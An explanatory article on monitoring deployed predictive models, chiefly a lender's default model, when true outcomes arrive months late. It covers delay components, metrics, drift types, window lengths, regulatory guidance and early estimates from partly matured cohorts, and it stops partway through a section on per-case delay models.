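# Monitoring a deployed model when true outcomes arrive late

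## What are delayed outcomes, and why do they make a deployed model hard to check?

A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns a prediction, often a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a card payment is fraudulent. The model is deployed once people or software act on its predictions. The outcome is what actually happens in the case, which machine-learning papers usually call the label or the ground truth. A delayed outcome becomes known only weeks, months or years after the prediction, and until then nobody can check whether the prediction was right.

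A deployed model can go wrong because customers change, the economy shifts, or a data feed starts sending blanks, so operators monitor it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes monitoring as continuously observing a system in production, by collecting and analysing data, to keep its operation stable and its predictions good. Operators usually check predictions by comparing them with outcomes, which US bank regulators call outcomes analysis. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011, lists outcomes analysis alongside ongoing monitoring, a regular check that the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change.

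When outcomes arrive quickly, comparing them with the model's predictions shows roughly how well the model is working now. An electricity company that forecasts the next hour's demand can score its forecasts every hour, so it will know within hours if the model breaks. The comparison is still valid when outcomes arrive late, but it measures how well the model worked some time ago.

### A lender with a thirteen-month wait

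For example, a lender might make 10,000 loans a month and use a model to estimate the probability that each borrower will default within 12 months. About 4% of borrowers default, or 400 from each month's loans, and the lender records the outcomes one month after the 12 months end. The loans made in one month form a cohort, which lenders call a vintage. A cohort has matured once the lender has recorded all its outcomes.

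The Basel Committee (2022), which writes the international standards for bank capital, counts a borrower as in default when the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely or when a payment is more than 90 days overdue. With monthly payments, even a borrower who never pays takes about four months to pass the 90-day limit. The lender in this example counts a borrower as in default when a payment is 30 days overdue, so the first defaults can appear two months after the loan.

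Suppose it is 31 December 2026. The newest matured cohort is November 2025. Its last loans reached the end of their 12 months on 30 November 2026, and the results have just come in. The thirteen cohorts since then, which contain 130,000 loans, are still open. About 5,200 of those loans will default if the rate holds. If the model broke at the start of December 2025, the lender won't have results for a complete affected cohort until the end of January 2027. By then it will have made 140,000 loans with a broken model.

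Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, call such a stretch a "blind period". *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated the effect of delays on an alarm that went off when a classifier's precision (defined below) fell more than 5% from its starting level. With instant outcomes, the alarm went off shortly after the classifier began to degrade. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it had still not gone off when the simulation ended. It presumably would have in a longer simulation, but the harm would have continued until then.

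### Typical delays

Sethi and colleagues say that confirming an outcome in fraud detection usually takes one to six months. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives days or weeks for card payments, since the customer has to notice the charge and report it. Both figures are probably right for some of the traffic, with most outcomes confirmed quickly and some disputes taking longer.

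Credit outcomes take longer to arrive because they are defined over long periods. The Basel Committee has banks base their default probabilities on one-year default rates. According to *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024), US credit scores predict whether a borrower will be 90 or more days late on a payment at any time in the next eight quarters, so a full check takes two years.

Advertisers want to know whether a click will lead to a conversion, meaning a purchase or some other action they pay for. At the Chinese video company Kuaishou, *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) counts conversions up to 30 days after the click. Many conversions come much sooner, but in the sample of data from the advertising company Criteo that *MTL-MHOL* (2026) uses, 18.7% came four to eight days after the user first saw the advertisement and another 12.6% came after that, up to a limit of twelve days.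 Online purchases can also be refunded, so *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) allows three days for the purchase and three more for a refund.

Clinical prediction has some of the longest waits for outcomes, which Solozobov puts at months or years. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) adds that outcomes can be costly to obtain or unavailable, and that in a clinic the system's advice may change what happens to the patient.

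### What the delay consists of

The outcome delay runs from the prediction to the moment its true outcome is recorded and usable. It has three parts:

outcome delay = prediction horizon + reporting time + joining time

The prediction horizon is the period the prediction covers, which is 12 months for the lender. Reporting time is how long the outcome takes to reach the organisation's records. Joining time is how long it takes to match the outcome to the stored prediction, which can be difficult if a loan's account number has changed or nobody kept the predictions. For the lender, reporting and joining together take up the thirteenth month.

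The proportions differ a lot between fields. A card payment is fraudulent or genuine at the moment someone makes it, so the horizon is close to zero and nearly all the delay is reporting. In lending, nearly all the delay is horizon. Better data engineering can shorten the reporting and joining delays, but the only way to shorten the horizon is to choose a different outcome, such as whether the borrower defaults within three months.

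Every outcome therefore has two dates. Event time is when something happened, and availability time is when the monitor could first have used that information. If a payment becomes 30 days overdue on 14 March but appears in the monitor's database in mid-April, an estimate dated 31 March should not use it. Using it anyway is look-ahead leakage, a common reason past estimates look better than they could have been. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) defines the outcome delay, which it calls verification latency, as the outcome's availability time minus the input's availability time.

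Mixing up the dates of predictions and outcomes can produce misleading rates even without leakage. Li and colleagues date clicks and conversions separately, because the conversions that arrive today belong to clicks from any of the past 30 days, with more from busy days. The lender has the same problem over a longer period, since the defaults it records this month come from about a year of cohorts. If it had just doubled its lending and divided those defaults by this month's new loans, the default rate would appear to halve although no borrower had become safer. Each outcome has to be counted in the cohort in which the prediction was made.

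Some outcomes never arrive. Gomes and colleagues distinguish four settings, according to whether outcomes come immediately or late, and whether they come for all cases or only some. The hourly electricity forecast gets immediate outcomes for all cases. A spam filter whose users correct a few of its mistakes right away gets immediate outcomes for some cases. The lender has late outcomes for all cases if it looks only at the loans it made. If it also wants to know how the model does on applicants it refused, it has late outcomes for only some cases, which is the setting Gomes and colleagues found least explored. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, cover all four settings with one condition. The outcome of a case is usable at time t if someone supplies it and the time of the prediction plus the delay is no later than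 t. Late outcomes make an estimate of the model's performance out of date, and missing outcomes can also make it wrong if the model's decisions determine which ones are missing.

### Measuring performance

Suppose the lender flags every loan with a predicted default probability of 10% or more, and that in one matured cohort it flagged 240 of the 400 borrowers who defaulted and 720 of the 9,600 who repaid.

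Recall is the share of defaulters that the model flagged, here 240 of 400, or 60%. Specificity is the share of repayers that it did not flag, 8,880 of 9,600, or 92.5%. Precision is the share of flagged loans that defaulted, 240 of 960, or 25%. Accuracy is the share of all loans that the model classified correctly, here 91.2%. It is a poor guide when one outcome is rare, because a model that never flagged anyone would score 96%.

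The other measures use the predicted probabilities directly, without a threshold. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen repayer; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten loans given a 10% probability of default will default. A model can rank borrowers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. For example, halving every probability leaves the AUC unchanged but makes a calibrated model predict half the true default rate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for default and 0 for repayment. Lower is better, and both poor ranking and poor calibration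 raise it. Predicting 4% for every borrower would score 0.0384, so the lender's model has to score below that.

All of these require outcomes. Albanesi and Vamossy found that a widely used US credit score had an average AUC of about 0.85, with a notable drop during the 2007–2009 crisis. A lender that checked the score in mid-2008 using only complete outcomes would have been evaluating it on people scored in mid-2006, before the crisis began.

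### Three kinds of change

Input drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of a model's inputs X. For example, the lender starts advertising to students, and its applicants become younger, with shorter credit histories. If applicants with the same inputs still default as often as before, so that P(Y|X) is unchanged for the outcome Y, statisticians call the drift covariate shift. Even then, the model may perform worse because it learned little about students.

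Concept drift is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, P(Y|X). For example, if a large local employer announces that it will close next year, loan applicants may report the same incomes and debts as earlier applicants did but be more likely to default.

Prevalence shift is a change in how common each outcome is, P(Y). Say the default rate doubles to 8%, while defaulters as a group still look the way defaulters used to look, and repayers the way repayers did. Prati and de Faria point out that accuracy and precision then move although recall and specificity do not. With the lender's figures:

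| | 4% default | 8% default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defaulters flagged | 240 of 400 | 480 of 800 |
| Repayers flagged | 720 of 9,600 | 690 of 9,200 |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Precision | 25% | 41% |
| Accuracy | 91.2% | 89.9% |

The model can tell the two groups apart exactly as well as before, but it would look slightly worse judged by accuracy and much better judged by precision.

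The shift can still cause harm. The three kinds overlap, and by Bayes' rule a doubling of the default rate under these conditions also changes P(Y|X). A borrower whose true risk was 10% now has a risk of about 19%, but the model still predicts 10%. A lender that only ranks applicants could tolerate this error, but one that sets interest rates from the probabilities would undercharge nearly everyone.

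Telling the kinds of drift apart in real data takes care. *Quantiles of Heterogeneous Coefficients in Observed Populations* (2026) compares mortgages from 2007 and 2009 to test whether serious delinquency fell among borrowers with the same credit score, or whether lenders had moved towards people with higher scores. Within 24 months of the loan, serious delinquency was lower for the 2009 borrowers across the range of scores shown, from 620 to 800, and the gap was larger at the low end. A changed mix of scores therefore can't fully explain the improvement. For a model whose only input is the credit score, this is concept drift. For a model with more inputs, it might partly be input drift, if lenders in 2009 were also more selective about things the score leaves out. Nobody could have completed the comparison before the end of 2011, because the last of the 2009 loans needed 24 months of outcomes.

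### Evidence that arrives before the outcome

According to Solozobov, a monitor without outcomes can detect input drift and, in part, prevalence shift, but not concept drift. Even so, the lender has more than one thing to check on 31 December 2026.

The lender has matured outcomes, which measure the model's performance directly, for loans made up to November 2025. For many of the loans made since, it has partly known outcomes. A borrower from June 2026 who has already defaulted will remain counted as a default, but one who has paid so far may still default. For loans made this morning, the lender has the inputs and the predicted probabilities, which can show that the applicants have changed but not whether the model predicts well for them. It can also run a second model on the same loans and track how often the two disagree. Growing disagreement means that at least one model is making more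 mistakes or that the cases have become harder to predict, but two models trained on the same old loans can keep agreeing while both are wrong.

In all these cases, the most trustworthy evidence is the oldest. Li and colleagues write of training an advertising model that "fresh supervision is incomplete, while complete supervision is stale." Their own live trial took eight days, but they computed the results only after every group of users had passed the 30-day conversion window. An equally strict test of a model the lender introduced today would have to wait until the end of February 2028, when the outcomes for the January 2027 cohort will be complete.

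## How is reliability measured once outcomes have matured, and how old is the answer?

To measure performance from matured outcomes, an evaluator first has to decide which predictions to include. Prati and de Faria turn their condition for a usable outcome into an observation mask, which equals 1 for a prediction that the evaluator may score at time t and 0 for any other:

O(k, t) = 1 if k + Dₖ ≤ t and Aₖ = 1, otherwise 0

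Here k is the time of the prediction, Dₖ is its outcome delay, and Aₖ is 1 if someone sought the outcome and 0 otherwise. For the lender, Aₖ is 1 for every applicant it lends to and 0 for every applicant it refuses.

The lender's delay is 13 months, so on 1 December 2026 the mask includes loans made up to the end of October 2025, and October 2025 is the newest matured cohort. Those loans are 13.5 months old on average, because the lender made them throughout the month. They will be 14.5 months old when the November cohort matures at the end of December. The lender's newest complete measurement is therefore always between 13.5 and 14.5 months out of date. Its dashboard should label the figure "recall on loans made in October 2025" rather than "current recall", because the loans are more than a year old.

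### Waiting for the whole cohort

The lender has to apply the 13-month wait to every loan in a cohort, including the ones that default early. An early default is final, but it takes the full 13 months to confirm that a borrower repaid. If the lender counted each loan as soon as it knew the result, its sample would contain too many defaulters.

If defaults fall evenly between the second and twelfth months of a loan, then by 31 December 2026 the records will already include about 2,000 defaulters from the thirteen open cohorts. Adding them to the November 2025 cohort, which has 400 defaulters and 9,600 repayers, raises the calculated default rate from 4% to 20%. If the model flagged 60% of these early defaulters, as it did in the November cohort, its precision would seem to rise from 25% to 67% even though the model had not changed.

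According to Prati and de Faria, scoring only the cases whose outcomes have arrived gives a late but unbiased estimate, provided that neither the delay nor which outcomes arrive depends on the model or the outcome. If either does, the estimate is biased. Waiting a fixed time before scoring the whole cohort makes the delay the same for defaulters and repayers.

The right waiting period is less obvious when outcomes keep arriving with no fixed end, as in fraud. Suppose customers report 95% of frauds within 90 days, and a card company treats every payment not disputed by then as genuine. If the model flags late-reported frauds as often as the rest, measured recall will be about right, but a true precision of 40% will be measured as 38%. Waiting 180 days would reduce the error but double the age of the answer. Most companies would probably do better to publish at 90 days and correct the figure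 later, as long as they keep the original figure next to the corrected one.

Missing outcomes need a separate check. If the company investigates a random tenth of its payments, the sample is smaller but still representative. If it investigates only the payments its model flagged, waiting longer will not make the sample representative.

### Which prediction to score

The lender should score the probability that its model gave when the borrower applied. So it has to store that probability at the time, along with the date, the inputs, the model version and the decision. Rerunning today's model on last year's applications is easier, but it usually makes the results look better.

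Rerunning today's model on the October 2025 loans can give a misleading score, partly because the lender may have trained the model on those loans. A model refitted in December 2026 could have learned from their outcomes, and a model that had memorised them would score 100%. The inputs may also have changed, because a credit bureau corrected a file or an engineer redefined "income". Rerunning the model also hides operational failures. If a data feed sent blanks for a week in October 2025, the lender made real loans that week on poor predictions, but a rerun on the repaired data would not show the problem.

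Some models make several predictions about a case before its outcome arrives. An airline might predict at departure whether a flight will land late, then update the prediction as other flights land. Continuous re-evaluation is a way of scoring the whole sequence:

1. Store the prediction made when the case arrives.
2. Each time a set number of outcomes from other cases has come in and updated the model, run the updated model on the waiting case and store the new prediction with its time.
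3. When the outcome arrives, score every stored prediction for that case.
4. Average the scores by stage of the wait, for example at the start, halfway through and just before the outcome.

Dividing each wait into equal fractions lets a one-hour flight and a ten-hour flight both count towards the "halfway" score. Otherwise the later scores would come only from long flights, which may be easier or harder to predict. Each new prediction uses only what the model had learned by that point, so the method avoids the problems of rerunning today's model.

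Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, used this method to test 15 classifiers on six synthetic and six real data streams with artificial delays. They compared each classifier's prediction on arrival with its prediction after 100 more outcomes had come in. On drifting streams, the later predictions recovered performance lost to the delay. On stable streams they brought no improvement, presumably because the new outcomes added little to what the classifiers had already learned.

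Prati and de Faria point out that continuous re-evaluation assumes every outcome arrives eventually. If some never do, the evaluator can follow only the cases whose outcomes arrive, which may not be typical.

The lender should judge the model by the prediction that someone acted on. The lender decides on the day of the application whether to lend, so only the arrival prediction, made that day, can show whether the model is good at that decision. A prediction made in month nine will be much better at spotting defaulters because it can use eight months of payments. It's useful for deciding whom to call about arrears or how much money to set aside for losses. The lender should score it separately for those purposes, because averaging the two scores would make the lending decisions look better than they were.

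### When the lender has already replaced the model

Even with good records, if the lender refits its model every January, it never has matured outcomes for the version in use. The 2026 version's first cohort, from January 2026, matures at the end of February 2027, two months after the lender has replaced that version. Its last cohort matures at the end of January 2028.

A version must be in use for more than 14 months for the lender to see any matured results before replacing it, because a cohort takes one month to fill and its results arrive 13 months later. With a refit every two years, the lender would have matured results for the current version only in its last ten months of use. With quarterly refits, the newest version with a complete record at the end of December 2026 would be the one from the third quarter of 2025, five versions before the current one.

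The lender could instead evaluate its refitting procedure. If it builds each version with the same code, inputs and length of history, the results for the 2023, 2024 and 2025 versions are evidence of how well such versions usually work. The lender can't use them to detect a mistake in the 2026 refit, and they are much weaker evidence if it adds a new data source or changes its method.

The lender could also test the new version on matured loans that it kept out of the training data. In January 2027 it has outcomes for loans made up to November 2025, so it might train on loans made up to August and test on the last three months. This gives a result straight away, but the training data end three months earlier than necessary. If the lender then refits on all the matured loans, it deploys a slightly different model from the one it tested. The test loans are also more than a year old, so a good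 result shows only that the new version would have worked then.

A comparison with the old version is more informative than either test alone. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), which supervises US national banks, recommended this comparison, called parallel outcomes analysis, in guidance it has since withdrawn. The bank tests the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted model against actual outcomes, and if the adjusted model is no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the original. The lender can do this immediately on old loans, and it can also keep the 2026 version running in the background after January 2027 and score both versions on the same new loans 13 months later. If both do badly on a cohort, its borrowers were probably harder to predict, but if only the new version does badly, the refit is the more likely cause.

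Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, banks normally validate a model before first using it. When a bank has to start sooner, the guidance recommends telling users about the model's limitations and considering controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. A model version with no matured outcomes probably deserves similar treatment for its first year, even if it has passed every available test.

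### How much history to average

Using only the latest matured cohort gives the lender its most current estimate of recall, but that cohort contains only about 400 defaulters. If true recall is 60%, chance alone could move the estimate by five points either way. Averaging over more cohorts reduces this variation, but the estimate then reflects older loans.

A sliding window gives equal weight to the last W cases and none to earlier ones. Exponential fading multiplies the running total by a number α, slightly below 1, each time a new case arrives, and gives the new case a weight of 1 − α. Prati and de Faria note that with a window, the evaluator must store every case in it to subtract each one when it drops out, while fading needs only a running table of counts.

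The lender can apply either method to whole cohorts. An exponentially weighted average with α = 0.8 gives the newest matured cohort 20% of the weight, the one before it 16%, then 12.8%, and so on. According to formulas in Prati and de Faria for independent cases, this average has the same sampling variance as a plain average of (1 + α)/(1 − α) = 9 cohorts, and under steady drift it lags the newest cohort by α/(1 − α) = 4 months. A nine-month window also lags by four months. For any α, the two methods have the same lag when their variances are equal, so neither has an advantage under steady drift.

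When four cohorts from after a sudden change have matured, data from before the change still makes up 56% of the nine-month window, compared with 41% of the weight under fading. After nine cohorts, the window has no old data left, but fading still gives it 13% of the weight. Fading therefore responds sooner but takes longer to reflect the change fully. The window's average can also jump when current performance hasn't changed. For example, it will improve when an unusually bad cohort drops out after nine months.

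To see how long a window should be, suppose that the model's performance moves steadily by r a month. The window covers W months of predictions, n cases a month, and the newest prediction in it is D months old. The average prediction is then D + W/2 months old, so the estimate is off by r(D + W/2) because of its age. If individual results have variance s², sampling adds a variance of s²/(nW). The expected squared error is the sum of the squared staleness error and the sampling variance:

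r²(D + W/2)² + s²/(nW)

Lengthening the window increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the best length:

r²(D + W/2) = s²/(nW²)

A model with about 90% accuracy has s² = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If it handles 1,000 cases a month and its accuracy drifts by half a percentage point a month (r = 0.005), the equation with no delay reduces to W³ = 7.2, and the best window is 1.9 months. A six-month delay shortens the best window to 0.75 months. The table also applies the same rate of drift to the lender's figures, with a 13-month delay. Only the 400 defaulters a month count towards recall.

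| | Delay | Cases a month | Best window | Error from staleness | Sampling error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, no delay | 0 months | 1,000 | 1.9 months | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Accuracy, six-month delay | 6 months | 1,000 | 0.75 months | 3.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Lender's accuracy | 13 months | 10,000 | 0.16 months | 6.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Lender's recall | 13 months | 400 | 1.3 months | 6.8 points | 2.1 points |

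With a long delay, the choice of window has little effect on the total error. In the six-month example, keeping the 1.9-month window would raise the error only from 3.4 to 3.5 points. Ten times as many cases would reduce it only to 3.1, because the delay alone accounts for 3.0 points, whatever the window.

The lender shouldn't take these illustrative figures as a reason to measure accuracy on five days of loans, because the calculation assumes that performance drifts at a constant rate in one direction. If the lender knew that rate and direction, it could correct for them, so r is better understood as a guess at how fast performance might be changing. If performance instead wanders, with independent monthly changes that are typically half a point up or down, the changes partly cancel, and the best window in the 1,000-case example becomes 3.3 months whatever the delay. With a six-month delay,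 staleness then contributes 1.3 points of error and sampling 0.5. Staleness is still the larger error, but the case for very short windows depends on steady drift.

The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, but borrowers in the same economy are not. Prati and de Faria measured how much this matters for two fixed classifiers. On half-hourly records from an electricity market, the variance of the average error rate was nine times what it would have been with independent cases, making the sampling error three times as large. On airline delays, they estimated that the variance was only 1.04 times as large. Some of the excess in the electricity data may have been real drift, which they didn't separate out. A lender could check its own data by comparing how much recall varies between cohorts with how much it would vary by chance if cases were independent.

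### When the outcome is rare

A short window may contain no cases of the outcome that matters. Recall is then zero divided by zero. Prati and de Faria warn that common software quietly reports it as 0, which can set off a false alarm. They give a rule for how long a window must be to keep the probability of this below a chosen level δ:

W ≥ D + ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − pb))

In this rule, p is the share of cases with the rare outcome, and b is the share of cases whose outcome someone checks. W and D are numbers of cases, not months. W counts back from today, so it includes cases still waiting for outcomes.

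For the lender, p is 0.04 and b is 1. To keep the chance of having no defaulters below 1%, it needs ln(100)/0.0408, or about 113, matured loans. But the outcomes of 130,000 loans are not yet known, so the window has to reach back about 130,113 loans to include 113 matured ones.

Fraud is much rarer. In a public set of card transactions that Prati and de Faria use, 0.173% are fraudulent, so the same calculation requires about 2,660 transactions with known outcomes. If a company investigates a random 10% of its transactions, it needs about 26,600 transactions to get that many outcomes. At 1,000 transactions a day and a 30-day delay, the window would have to cover about 57 days, the first 30 of which provide no outcomes.

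This is the minimum for calculating recall at all, and one fraud is far too few for a precise estimate. To estimate a recall of 60% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the lender needs about 370 defaulters, which means more than 9,000 loans.

The rule also assumes that rare cases arrive independently, but they often come in bursts. Prati and de Faria simulated two kinds of rare event that each made up about 8% of cases and arrived in bursts. If the events had arrived independently, fewer than 1% of 60-case windows would have contained none, but 58% did. Fraud can behave like this, since one criminal may use a batch of stolen cards within minutes. An evaluator should therefore report how many frauds each figure is based on, and report recall as undefined when there were none.

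### Separating the model from the default rate

As the earlier example of a doubled default rate showed, precision can change while recall and specificity stay the same. A falling default rate can make a sound model look much worse. Suppose the lender gets a better model with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and then the economy improves and the default rate falls from 4% to 2%. Out of 10,000 loans:

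| | 4% default | 2% default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defaulters flagged | 320 of 400 | 160 of 200 |
| Repayers flagged | 480 of 9,600 | 490 of 9,800 |
| Precision | 40% | 25% |

A manager who saw only the fall in precision might order a refit, although the model still catches the same share of defaulters and wrongly flags the same share of repayers. The fall does affect the staff who review flagged loans, because three-quarters of those loans are now good. The lender may need a higher threshold or a recalibrated model, but it has no evidence that the model has become worse at ranking borrowers.

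The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, has the same weakness, though it is a popular summary when one outcome is rare. Prati and de Faria simulated a classifier with recall and specificity both fixed at 85% and cut the share of positive cases from 50% to 5%. F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.36. In another simulation, they changed the relation between inputs and outcomes, and F1 fell from 1.00 to 0.40. F1 alone couldn't distinguish the harmless change from the harmful one. Specificity could, because it fell by 26 percentage points in the second simulation, whereas both it and recall stayed within one point of their starting values in the first.

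A similar pattern appeared in the electricity data, with a classifier that was no longer updated after 20,000 cases. The share of positive cases had a correlation of 0.55 with F1 and 0.45 with accuracy. Its correlations with recall and specificity were 0.11 and 0.12, small enough to be chance. This fits the theory, though other things in the electricity market were changing at the same time.

Recall and specificity should therefore be tracked separately, each with its own margin of error. The lender can easily estimate specificity from its 9,600 repayers a month, but it has to estimate recall from 400 defaulters or fewer. In one set of simulations by Prati and de Faria, their monitor detected a sudden 20-point fall in recall 19% of the time when about 25 positive cases followed the change, and 85% when about 250 did. It detected a 20-point fall in specificity about 86% of the time, however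 rare positive cases were.

Pooling cohorts can make overall recall depend on their default rates. Suppose recall was 60% in a cohort with 400 defaulters and 40% in a later one with 800. The simple average is 50%, but pooling the loans gives 560 of 1,200, or 47%, because the later cohort has more defaulters. If the numbers of defaulters were swapped, the same two recalls would give 53%. Calculating recall for each cohort before averaging avoids this. For continuous streams, Prati and de Faria suggest updating recall only when a positive case arrives and specificity only when a negative one does.

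Both measures stay fixed only under a pure prevalence shift, so other changes can move them even when those changes are harmless. A recession may raise the default rate and also bring in a new kind of defaulter, such as people with good credit histories who have just lost their jobs. Recall would then fall as defaults rose, and the lender would be right to treat that fall as a problem with the model. The lender also needs to check calibration separately, because neither measure captures it.

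### What US bank regulators recommend

The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, lets a bank do outcomes analysis through regular monitoring reports or through separate exercises such as back-testing, which compares past forecasts with what happened. It also lets the bank set its own limits for acceptable performance. If a model stays outside those limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it. How often the bank should monitor a model depends on the kind of model, how important it is and whether new data are available.

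The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, and the OCC (2026) later published a framework for examining banks' use of those systems. Conventional models, such as one that predicts loan defaults, remain under the April principles.

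SR 26-2 does not discuss long prediction horizons or late outcomes. The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, covered both more fully. The OCC asked banks to review each model at least once a year and to back-test it at intervals matching its forecast horizon. Annual reviews would not have made the lender's evidence more recent. At a review on 31 December 2026, its newest matured loans date from November 2025, so all its matured loans were made before the previous review.

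Because a model with a long horizon takes so long to back-test, the OCC in its 2011 guidance wanted banks to add "early warning" measures that start very shortly after the model comes into use, and to track performance over time. It warned that these could not replace back-testing. The regulators later withdrew the whole document, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring among the withdrawn texts.

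The advice is still sensible. The lender could compare the three-month default rate of flagged borrowers with that of the rest. Allowing one month for reporting, it would have the result after four months instead of thirteen. The comparison would miss borrowers who default later, so a model could do well on it and still predict default over the full year poorly.

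## Can outcomes that are only partly known be used early?

On 31 December 2026, the lender has three full months of records on the 10,000 loans it made in August. Ninety borrowers, or 0.9%, have defaulted. This is far below the usual 4%, but most defaults have not had time to happen. If 20% of defaults normally occur within three months, an ordinary cohort of this size would have had 80 by now, so August looks slightly worse than usual.

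Counting all borrowers who have paid so far as repayers also distorts measurements of the model's performance. If the lender flagged 960 of the August loans, including 54 of the 90 defaulters, the model's precision would appear to be 5.6% instead of about 25%. The predicted probabilities, which average 4%, would look more than four times too high. Leaving out the borrowers who have paid so far would instead make precision look too high, as explained earlier.

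Statisticians call an outcome censored when they know only that it had not happened by a certain date. A censored outcome still carries information. For example, Gaikwad (2026) notes in *Delay Complexity Dimension* that a user who has not bought anything a week after seeing an advertisement is less likely to buy at all. Similarly, a borrower's default risk might start at 4% and fall to about 3.2% after three months without a default.

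Sometimes waiting makes a case harder to judge. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients die, and in the first week the hospital confirms 80% of the survivals but none of the deaths. A patient with no recorded outcome after a week then has a 36% chance of dying, up from 10% at admission, so the doctors are less sure what will happen to this patient than they were at the start. Gaikwad shows mathematically that this can happen when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

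### Projecting the final number of defaults

A maturation curve gives the share of a cohort's eventual defaults that have normally occurred by each age. Dividing the August count of 90 by the three-month share of 0.2 gives an estimate of 450 eventual defaults, or 4.5% of the cohort.

Insurers have the same problem with claims that customers have not yet reported. Their chain-ladder method estimates the curve from cohorts of different ages, including incomplete ones:

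1. Put the cohorts in rows and their ages in columns, and enter the total number of defaults by each age.
2. For each pair of neighbouring ages, take the cohorts that have reached the later age. Divide their total at the later age by their total at the earlier one.
3. Multiply each cohort's latest count by all the growth factors it still has to go through.

| Loans made in | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | Projected total |
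| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 80 | 200 | 320 | 400 | 400 |
| February 2026 | 82 | 210 | 336 | | 420 |
| May 2026 | 78 | 190 | | | 380 |
| August 2026 | 90 | | | | 450 |

Between three and six months, defaults in the three oldest cohorts grew from 240 to 600, a factor of 2.5. The next factors are 656/410 = 1.6 and 400/320 = 1.25. Multiplying all three gives 5, so 20% of defaults occur in the first three months. In practice the lender would include every cohort it has, so that the last factor would not depend on a single cohort.

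A count like August's 90 typically varies by chance by about its square root, so the 95% range for the projection is roughly 3.6% to 5.4%, which includes the usual 4%. This range assumes the 20% is exact. If the lender had estimated that share from one matured cohort with 400 defaulters, the range would be 3.2% to 5.8%. With twelve such cohorts, it would be 3.5% to 5.5%.

A bigger worry is that the curve may have changed. If the August borrowers merely default sooner, so that 22.5% of their defaults occur within three months, the same 90 defaults project to 400 and nothing is wrong. This could happen if the lender had moved the first payment earlier. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) describes the same ambiguity in an earlier advertising model, which could fit its data with either a high conversion rate and long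 delays or a low rate and short delays. Older cases with complete outcomes helped distinguish the two, but August has no complete outcomes yet.

Even three more months might not settle the question. The lender should expect 225 defaults by six months if the risk has risen and the timing is normal, or 200 if ten defaults came early, and chance alone moves either figure by about 15.

To project recall or precision, the lender needs separate curves for flagged and unflagged loans, because riskier borrowers may default sooner. Suppose 25% of flagged defaulters default within three months, but only 12.5% of unflagged defaulters do. A normal cohort would have 60 flagged and 20 unflagged defaulters at three months, and recall would appear to be 75%. Dividing the first count by 25% and the second by 12.5% gives 240 and 160 eventual defaulters, and the correct recall of 60%.

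### Weighting the loans with known outcomes

Survival analysis, which began as the study of the time until a death or a mechanical failure, offers a way to calculate a Brier score from cohorts of different ages. The method is called inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting. It ignores pending loans and gives extra weight to similar loans that the lender has followed for longer:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²

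Here N is the number of loans, including pending ones. The predicted default probability is pᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. G(t) is the share of loans whose records are long enough to cover the first t months. A borrower who defaulted at age T has weight 1/G(T), one who went all 12 months without defaulting has weight 1/G(12), and one whose outcome is pending has weight 0.

Suppose the lender combines a matured cohort with one it has followed for six months. In each, 200 borrowers defaulted in the first six months. In the older cohort, another 200 defaulted later and 9,600 repaid. G is 1 up to six months and 0.5 afterwards, so the weights are as follows:

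| | Loans | Weight | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defaulted by six months | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Defaulted later | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Repaid | 9,600 | 2 | 19,200 |
| Pending | 9,800 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted default rate is 800/20,000, or 4%, which is correct. Treating the pending loans as repaid would give 3%, and dropping them without reweighting would give 5.9%.

The method does not score the new cohort alone. If no loan in the sample had 12 months of records, G(12) would be zero and the score would be undefined. In the example, all the evidence about repayers comes from the older loans, so the score mixes old and recent performance. The score is also biased if the length of a loan's record depends on its risk, which would happen if recent borrowers were riskier or if the lender sold its most doubtful loans and stopped following them.

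### Estimating the delay for each case

Maturation curves and weights treat large groups of cases alike. Advertisers wanted a separate estimate for each click, since some products sell within minutes and others after weeks of thought. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, fitted two models together. One predicts whether a user will ever convert, and the other predicts how long the conversion will take. Under this approach, the probability of having seen no conversion after a time e is:

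P(no conversion seen after time e) = 1 − p(x) + p(x)exp(−λ(x)e)

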